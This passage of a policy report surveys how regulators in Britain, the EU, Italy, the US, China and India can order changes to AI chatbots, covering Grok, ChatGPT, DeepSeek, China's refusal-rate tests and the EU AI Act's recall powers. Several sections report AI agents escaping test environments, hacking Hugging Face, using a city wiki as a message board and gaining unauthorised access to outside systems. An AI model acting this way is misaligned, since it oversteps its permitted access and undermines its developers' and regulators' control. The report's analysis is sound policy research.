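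Ofcom has reached no finding on the images. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered that some accounts without age verification could open pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. This is the only product change that clearly followed from the British investigation, and Ofcom says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

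Part of the delay arises because Ofcom must hear the company's reply to a provisional notice before it decides. A court could block X sooner, but *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains why this is difficult. Ofcom can begin the court process only while a breach continues, so a company can remove the grounds for a block by changing its product, even if it could easily reverse the change. An interim order also needs about as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom itself require urgent temporary action, with limits and safeguards. That would bring British powers closer to those Malaysia and Indonesia used, but it would also let Ofcom make wrong decisions faster.

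The EU case has a legal advantage because the Commission does not have to settle who authored the pictures. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report beforehand. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way.

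The evidence Vergnolle describes looks strong, but on 3 December 2026 she still treated the outcome as open. The Commission could impose measures or accept undertakings from X (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). Vergnolle also reports heavy American pressure on the EU to enforce the Digital Services Act less. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's court challenge to an earlier €120 million fine, which was unrelated to Grok (Cook and Chan 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Meanwhile, the EU has banned nudification apps directly under its AI Act, with effect from December 2026.

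### Data-protection law

Data-protection authorities can establish jurisdiction more easily. Their laws apply to anyone who handles personal data, which includes a company that trains a model on people's photographs or lets users alter them, whether or not any user shares the result. Britain's Information Commissioner opened an investigation into X and xAI, covering both the development and use of Grok, on the same day that Ofcom explained why it could not investigate the standalone Grok over illegal images.

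The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, and in urgent cases do so before a full investigation. The Italian authority, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no adequate legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, gave out inaccurate information about people, and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The order covered only data from people in Italy, but OpenAI could not run ChatGPT there without processing that data, so it closed the service to Italian users.

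In April the Garante listed what OpenAI would have to do to bring ChatGPT back to Italy, mostly by the end of the month. OpenAI published a notice for both users and non-users explaining how it used personal data in training. It gave Europeans a form for objecting to this use and a way to ask to have inaccurate information about themselves deleted. Returning users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent, and new users had to enter their date of birth. ChatGPT reopened in Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it closed.

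The changes affected the service around the model, and the Garante did not make OpenAI retrain the model itself. OpenAI told the Garante that correcting inaccuracies was not technically possible then, so a person ChatGPT had invented a story about could ask for deletion but not correction. The Garante completed its investigation only in December 2024, when it fined the company €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

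The Garante's next order had less effect. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found this wholly insufficient, and on 30 January it banned them from processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its main model, so anyone in Italy could download them and run the model without sending the company any data. OpenAI had more reason to cooperate, since it had a hosted product and paying European customers. DeepSeek later did accept a change in Italy under consumer law. The competition authority closed a case against it after the company committed to clearer warnings that its answers could be false.

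### American consumer-protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Since 2019 it has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as the data used to build them. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with orders that make a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, is the standard example. It told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on, but for most users the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off. It also used some users' photos to train its face-recognition technology. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the face data it had collected without consent and, within 90 days, the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos. The owner of Weight Watchers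 accepted a similar order in 2022 over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

These precedents offer weaker support than they seem to for ordering the deletion of a chatbot. The companies agreed to the terms, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. The models were also narrow, and a firm could train another from lawfully collected data. Deleting a general chatbot because some of its training data was unlawful would be a much heavier penalty, and a judge would probably ask whether a less drastic remedy would be enough.

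The FTC has also ordered a company to drop a feature of a generative AI product, though it later reversed the order. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, of letting customers generate detailed product reviews that had no basis in their own experience. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review service. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying the complaint had not established a violation and the order burdened AI innovation. By then the Commission had new leadership, and a new administration had told it to review past cases that might hold AI back.

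State attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, and on 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. It would also limit how human the chatbot seems, including its use of the first person, and restrict techniques that prolong conversations. These requests go well beyond the seven kinds of order set out earlier because they cover models that do not exist yet.

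The motion cites a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents accessed systems they should not have, including an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The incidents bear directly on whether OpenAI was entitled to call its products safe, which is the central question in a deception case. They are weaker support for having a county judge decide the terms on which a company trains its next model. Uthmeier responds that OpenAI itself has asked to be restrained. The motion describes the company as having asked the government to "tie them to the mast", and Uthmeier said that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down.

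A Florida injunction raises another form of the territorial problem from the Wakeley video. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI could respond by making a version of ChatGPT for Florida or by changing the product nationwide. A Florida version works for age limits and chatbot behavior, but a company cannot stop developing a model in Florida alone. OpenAI could also argue that federal law overrides the state's. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

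Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". In August, two months after Florida sued, it launched a separate ChatGPT for teenagers. Florida's suit may have contributed to the launch, but OpenAI was also facing private suits over harm to young users, and several states were regulating chatbots by statute.

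### How fast, and on what proof?

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT is probably the clearest example of a government order changing a chatbot. A single data protection authority, the Garante, made specific demands, OpenAI met them, and the service returned four weeks after it closed. The Garante did not have to prove a breach first, and much of its case rested on things anyone could check, such as the lack of a privacy notice and an age check.

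It is harder to tell whose pressure led X to change Grok. X's main restriction came twelve days after India's notice and within days of the two blocks and the British and Californian investigations, while the pictures were causing public outrage in many countries. Only the blocks had caused X any loss by then. But the restriction on the Grok account applied worldwide, and X had far more to lose in Britain, the EU and California than in Indonesia and Malaysia. Indonesia and Malaysia based their blocks on pictures publicly visible on X and on the company's replies, and they restored access largely because of what X said it had fixed.

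Regulators who must prove a breach before they act have been much slower. Eleven months after the images spread, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided whether X broke the law. Their eventual findings should be stronger than anything Malaysia or Indonesia relied on, but will describe an old version of Grok.

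## What can a government require when models must be registered?

Under a registration regime, a company has to satisfy the authority before it opens its service to the public and keep satisfying it afterwards. Ofcom and the European Commission, by contrast, must establish a breach before they can force a company to change its chatbot. China has the most developed registration regime for AI models. It covers more than a thousand services, and its test standard specifies how often a chatbot must refuse to answer.

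### The Interim Measures

China extended an existing filing system to chatbots. Recommendation algorithms came under filing rules in March 2022, and tools that synthesise text, voices or images followed in January 2023, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law-firm overview of Chinese AI rules (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that uses a model only for research or internal work does not have to file.

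Article 9 holds the provider responsible for a chatbot's answers as the producer of the content, whereas in American and British law who counts as the author is unsettled.

Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent answers that incite subversion, harm the nation's image, or undermine national unity and social stability. It also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, and protects people's privacy and reputation. Many democracies also restrict terrorist propaganda and protect reputations, but the rules on the nation's image and social stability go further because an accurate answer can break them. For example, a chatbot that correctly reported a deputy mayor's bribe could harm the nation's image.

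Under Article 17, the provider of any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm. The phrase is vague, but a public chatbot that will discuss any subject probably fits it. After launch, the provider must stop illegal output, correct the model by further training and report the illegal content to the authorities. If users do something illegal with the service, the provider must restrict them or cut them off, keep the records and report it. Inspectors can require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

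A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The Measures contain no appeal procedure, so a company would have to appeal under general administrative law.

Under Article 20, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), tells other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. The article gave a written basis to something China was already doing. It had started blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

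### The test a chatbot must pass

The Measures include no method for judging whether a model upholds socialist values. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, from February 2024, provided a testing procedure that companies had to carry out themselves, submitting the report when they filed. A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has set out the tests since 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

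The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern socialist values, which cover subversion and separatism as well as violence, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for sensitive uses such as medicine. The company then builds the test materials and runs the checks below.

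| Material | Minimum size | Check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not set | People check 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images; software checks 10% of the data | 96% acceptable by the human check, 98% by software |
| Keyword list | 10,000 terms, updated weekly | Used in automated checks | None |
| General question bank | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updated monthly | People check answers to 1,000 random questions; software does the same | 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
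| Questions the model must refuse | 500, updated monthly | 300 random questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 500, updated monthly | 300 random questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The limit on refusals is a check on over-compliance, and few of the laws described so far have such a check. The questions a model must answer have to cover subjects including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by refusing everything about Chinese politics. The answers also have to avoid the 31 risks, so the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects as well as to refuse other questions.

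The company writes its own test questions, so a cautious company's test is harder than a careless one's. As well as using these reports, the CAC had special teams audit models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions, according to an account by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that Pan and Xu quote.

The standard is formally only a recommendation, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions. But its introduction ties it to filing and registration, so a company that wants to file has good reason to follow it. According to a translators' note to the Standardization Administration of China text, it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete hard and replace their models quickly.

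Several of the requirements apply to models already in use. The provider must assess a model again after each important update, correct safety problems by further training, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material. If a model runs on a phone, the provider must be able to send it new keyword lists and security patches whenever the phone goes online. This gives the authorities a way to change copies that don't run on the provider's servers, but only those in official apps.

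### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions that use someone else's filed model had completed a simpler registration with local offices. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In Beijing, filing now takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Although this is quick for a licence, it is a long wait for a company that releases a new model every quarter.

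The regime has also expanded. Labels on AI-generated content became mandatory in September 2025. Rules on services that imitate human companionship took effect in July 2026, and the CAC's latest list includes one such service and three services that run on phones.

The CAC also runs campaigns against services already on the market. A campaign from April to July 2025 is the clearest example of Chinese regulators changing deployed models. According to the CAC's own report, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the company 360 improved its detection of politically sensitive and pornographic content. Pan and Xu tested only a 2023 version of Baichuan's model, so their study cannot show what the campaign changed. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of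 illegal information, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### The case for a register

One nonpolitical use of registration is tracing a model to the company responsible for it. A Chinese app that uses a filed model must display the model's name and filing number, so someone who gets dangerous advice from the app can find out whose model produced it. The regulator knows whom to contact and does not have to argue about jurisdiction. Italy's data protection authority lacked this advantage when it questioned the companies behind DeepSeek.

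Registration can also help against fraud. A public list lets people check a developer's claim that an app runs on a well-known model, and the labelling rules make it harder to pass off a synthetic face or voice as real. The regulator can ask about these protections before the service opens.

Child safety is probably the best argument for checking a service in advance. Under the Chinese standard, a service suitable for minors must let guardians limit the time children spend on it and must not sell them things they are too young to buy. Other services must keep minors out. The Italian authority objected to ChatGPT's lack of an age check only after the service had been open for four months.

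The register's effect is harder to judge. Fraudsters have no reason to file, and the Measures don't cover a person who runs downloaded weights at home. The 2026 campaign covered 14,000 products, more than six times as many as are on the register. This suggests that many services operate outside the rules, although the CAC may have acted against some of them for reasons other than a missing filing. There seems to be no study of whether the register has reduced fraud or harm to children.

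A government could also get these benefits without the political tests. It could require a name, a contact and an age check without setting a refusal rate for questions about subversion. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest models to notify the Commission but not to get its permission.

### What audits find in Chinese models

In a peer-reviewed study in *PNAS Nexus*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations and measured how often the model refused, how long its answers were, and how often an answer missed the key facts entirely.

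When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even excluding refusals. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM fell within the American range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

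Counting refusals can miss a lot, because a model can also give an answer that avoids the question. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each as a social issue in China. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives censored articles. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the two can be compared. It gave an error or a blank reply on only 12 topics. On 72 others, about 11%, the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

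The 72 cases are good evidence that something between the reasoning and the answer changed the subject. They do not show that the model had learned the censored facts, because the reasoning may only have repeated words from the prompt. The measure also counts an answer as a failure if it discusses the topic in other words.

The second half of the audit is weaker. Qiu and colleagues fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as what R1 should have said. Words such as "objective", "transparency" and "review" appeared often in V3's replies and were missing from R1's. They read this as suppression, but V3 may have used those words because it was reviewing the text it was given. They also found that "innovation" and "enhance" were more common in R1's answers and linked this to the language of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, but those words are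 common in ordinary Chinese business writing too.

In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published a better-controlled test in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had a Chinese, a foreign and a fictional version, identical except for the place names and the government concerned. Half asked for help organising people, for example for a petition or a strike, and half for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. The researchers also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government.

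Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in fictional places. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but referred the user to official channels when the request named Chinese cities instead.

The Chinese models' refusals depended more on whether a request involved organising than on whether the user opposed the government. They refused 59.7% of requests for help with organising and 32.6% of the others. Even when the user supported the government, they refused more than half of the organising requests. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors tolerating a good deal of criticism but removing posts that might bring people together. The models were less tolerant of criticism than those censors, and refused 42%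 of requests to help one person write or research it. Three of the models could correctly label such requests as involving no mobilisation 95% of the time, so they were not refusing because they mistook the requests for organising.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often deflected requests without refusing them, doing so in 23% of answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. An outside auditor who tests these models only in English, or counts only refusals, will therefore get a misleading picture of what Chinese users see.

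### Orders or training data?

A Chinese model may avoid a subject because its developer trained it to do so to comply with the Measures, or because it learned from Chinese internet text from which censors had already removed the subject. Only the first cause is an effect of registration, so the second would remain even if China repealed the Measures.

There is good evidence that training data matters. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. The models that did so include GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*. Both were built by American companies and do not have to satisfy the CAC.

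Pan and Xu offer three reasons to think that training data doesn't fully explain the refusals. The first comes from comparing languages. If gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is useful evidence, though a model trained mostly on Chinese text could have the same gaps when it answers in English.

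On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models behaved much more alike. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese models are simply worse, or cautious about everything. It is weaker evidence against the idea that training data explains the difference on sensitive questions, because censors have removed those subjects from the Chinese internet.

Their third clue was that ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the Measures took effect. But ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that its university origin may explain the difference. They call their study observational and do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. The study is also dated, since they wrote the questions in June 2023 and three of the four Chinese models are from that year.

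The matched requests used by Liu and colleagues rule out more, including general caution about politics, which would make a model refuse a petition in Canada as readily as one in China. But the researchers stress that their design cannot show why the models treat China differently. Developers may make their models refuse broadly because the rules are vague and mistakes can have serious consequences, but caution learned from other safety training, or the training data, could also play a part. The American models, which no Chinese regulator had approved, still refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, possibly because organising a protest in China is more dangerous for the user. In the study's broader comparison, Chinese models seemed more cautious than American ones about political requests in particular, but this result could easily have arisen by chance, and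 it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

Both causes probably contribute, and the rules probably account for much of the outright refusal. A model that lacks information about a subject tends to guess, as the Liu Xiaobo answer may illustrate, whereas consistent refusal usually comes from training or a filter. The Chinese standard requires such refusals and sets a pass mark for them. Testing the same model shortly before and after its developer prepared it for filing would give much stronger evidence, because the original training data would be the same.

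The distinction also matters outside China. A filter on a company's servers affects only the people who use that service, but refusals trained into published weights are copied along with them, so a condition set by a Chinese regulator can affect a user in Brazil. Liu and colleagues could not tell how much of the behaviour they measured comes from the weights.

### India's two-week permission rule

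India tried a much lighter form of advance control in 2024. In February, Google's chatbot Gemini told a user that some experts had described Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. In an advisory on 1 March, weeks before a general election, his ministry told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, to label the models' answers as possibly unreliable, and to report back within 15 days.

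The advisory did not define "under-tested" or specify which office would decide or how long a decision would take. It also had no clear basis in statute. But the platforms that received it could not safely ignore it, because they depend on the government's view of whether they have kept their immunity from liability for users' posts. After start-ups and investors objected, Chandrasekhar said that only large platforms would need permission. He presented the requirement as a kind of insurance for companies that users might otherwise sue.

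On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory and dropped the permission requirement. Platforms could then offer an under-tested model as long as they labelled it and warned users that its answers might be wrong. The requirement had lasted two weeks, too short to show what officials would have demanded in return for permission. It was cruder than the Chinese system in that an Indian platform could only ask and wait, whereas a Chinese company can test its model against published pass marks before it files. The replacement kept an instruction that AI models must not threaten the integrity of elections, but left platforms to work out which answers about a candidate would do so.

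## What can the European Union order under its AI Act?

The EU's AI Act mainly gives the European Commission power to demand changes to a model after its release, whereas China's rules apply before a chatbot opens to the public. The power covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission exercises it through its AI Office. All providers of these models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

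### From an alert to a recall

Outside experts can start the process. The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent members, most of them academics. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority of the panel. The AI Office can also act without an alert. Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for documents and information, and the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply even if its model is harmless.

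If the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The office can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets evaluators ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. Evaluators can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what they tried.

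The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case, much as it did with TikTok under the Digital Services Act.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with the documentation, copyright and representation duties, mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A request to mitigate a risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In the text that the European Commission publishes, a request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such condition, only the general one that any request be "necessary and appropriate". The written test is therefore looser for the most drastic measure than for the milder one. Judges would probably narrow this gap, because EU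 law requires measures to be proportionate, and the Commission would struggle to show without an evaluation that nothing short of withdrawal would be enough.

### Why a request binds

A provider that ignores an Article 93 request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than $10 billion, based on its 2024 revenue. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the failure must be intentional or negligent.

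A provider's rights are clearest when it faces a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted. Article 93 doesn't require a hearing before the Commission makes a request, and the dialogue is optional. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a general right to be heard before an authority acts against them, so a court would probably expect the Commission to hear the provider first.

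The Commission can act faster under Article 5 of the implementing regulation, which lets it order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs to find only that the Act appears to have been breached (a prima facie finding). The article sets no time limit on such an order, whereas interim measures under the Digital Services Act last for a fixed period that the Commission can renew.

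The legal basis for this power looks weak. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act that call for detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that a power to keep a product off the market is much more than a procedural detail and that only the EU's legislators could create it. No court has yet considered the point.

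Companies can challenge Commission decisions in the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul other measures as unlawful but not rewrite them. Recital 169 of the Act, as reproduced by DATUREX, states that the court can review all "decisions" of the Commission. A "request" is not obviously a decision, but EU courts look at a measure's legal effects more than its title, and a request backed by a fine has substantial legal effects. Suing does not suspend the measure, so a company with a withdrawn model would have to persuade a judge to restore it during the case, which might take years.

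### What the Commission has used so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had used only the power to request information. It had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no Article 93 request, no interim measure and no fine, and the scientific panel had published no alert.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. More than 30 providers received one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission prefers such talks, which its staff call technical compliance dialogues, and treats its formal powers as a fallback.

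The Commission's tone hardened in September after a series of incidents with OpenAI's agents, which in one case had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, as the Act requires for serious incidents, but a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it had arrived. When asked on 11 September what the Act could do, he said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

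In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests followed two break-ins over the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

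Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these break-ins. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both models broke out during tests. If the exemption applies, the Commission cannot punish the companies directly for the break-ins. It can still ask what the break-ins reveal about models already on sale, because a company that cannot contain a model in a test may also have misjudged the risks of the one it sells. The questions sent in November, about how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security, fit that approach.

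Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' declarations about themselves, because the heaviest duties depend on those declarations.

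### National authorities and the Digital Omnibus

Several authorities share supervision of AI systems, as opposed to models. The AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National authorities handle the rest, such as a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

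National authorities have a blunter power than the one in Article 93. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. But many of these authorities were slow to start work. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) notes that only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

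National authorities also have less to enforce than the Act's drafters planned. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, authorities can mainly enforce the Act's bans on certain practices and its transparency rules, which require chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine.

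### The nudification ban

The Omnibus also expanded the Act's list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026, it has included AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for ignoring an Article 93 request.

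A ban is harder to write for general image generators, which can make "undressing" pictures without being designed to, than for purpose-built apps. Under a May 2026 compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the ban covers a general tool if the abusive output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. Suggested safeguards include refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and ways for people to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable ways to get round them. A provider that learns of a successful workaround must respond.

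The ban is in effect a standing order to every image generator on the EU market to add a safeguard, and regulators can check compliance by trying to generate the banned images. It covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it usually doesn't apply to a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini. Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal that prompted the ban were of that sort. The ban also excludes cartoons, medical uses and images made with consent. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that it is still unsettled how much protection is adequate, and that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

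### Could "systemic risk" cover political answers?

The Commission's strongest powers over models rest on a much wider ground, systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole", in Springlex's copy of the text.

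If a chatbot with a hundred million European users described one party more kindly than its rivals in the months before a European election, an official could call the slant a systemic risk with only a slight stretch of the term. Many voters would see the answers, and a distorted election affects society as a whole. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives effects on democratic processes and the spread of false content as examples of systemic risk. The Commission also counts harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks it now polices.

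The best reply is that, under the first part of the definition, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a small, outdated model can favour a political party just as easily as the most advanced one. This works well against a complaint about bias but less well against one about persuasion, since a more capable model may be better at changing people's minds.

The Act's voluntary code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, also points towards a narrow reading. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which does not really describe a slant that a model picked up from its training data. But signatories must also look for other risks under the Act's broad headings,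 and the code's examples of these include false content. The code therefore shows the Commission's current priorities but does not prevent it from acting on other risks.

To request mitigation, the Commission would need an evaluation showing a serious concern across the Union. An evaluator cannot measure slant in a model's answers without deciding what a neutral answer would be, and the Act sets no standard for neutrality. A court could annul a request based on the Commission's own idea of balance.

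Courts would probably uphold a request based on a documented campaign of mass deception and reject one based on a single false answer or one party's complaint. The outcome is less certain for a steady political slant in a popular model, where the Commission's dialogue with the company may matter more than the definition of systemic risk. A company that expects years in court while its model is off the market may prefer to promise a "mitigation" of its political answers. The Commission can then close the case without a judge deciding whether the slant was a systemic risk.

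### What could be recalled from an open-weight model?

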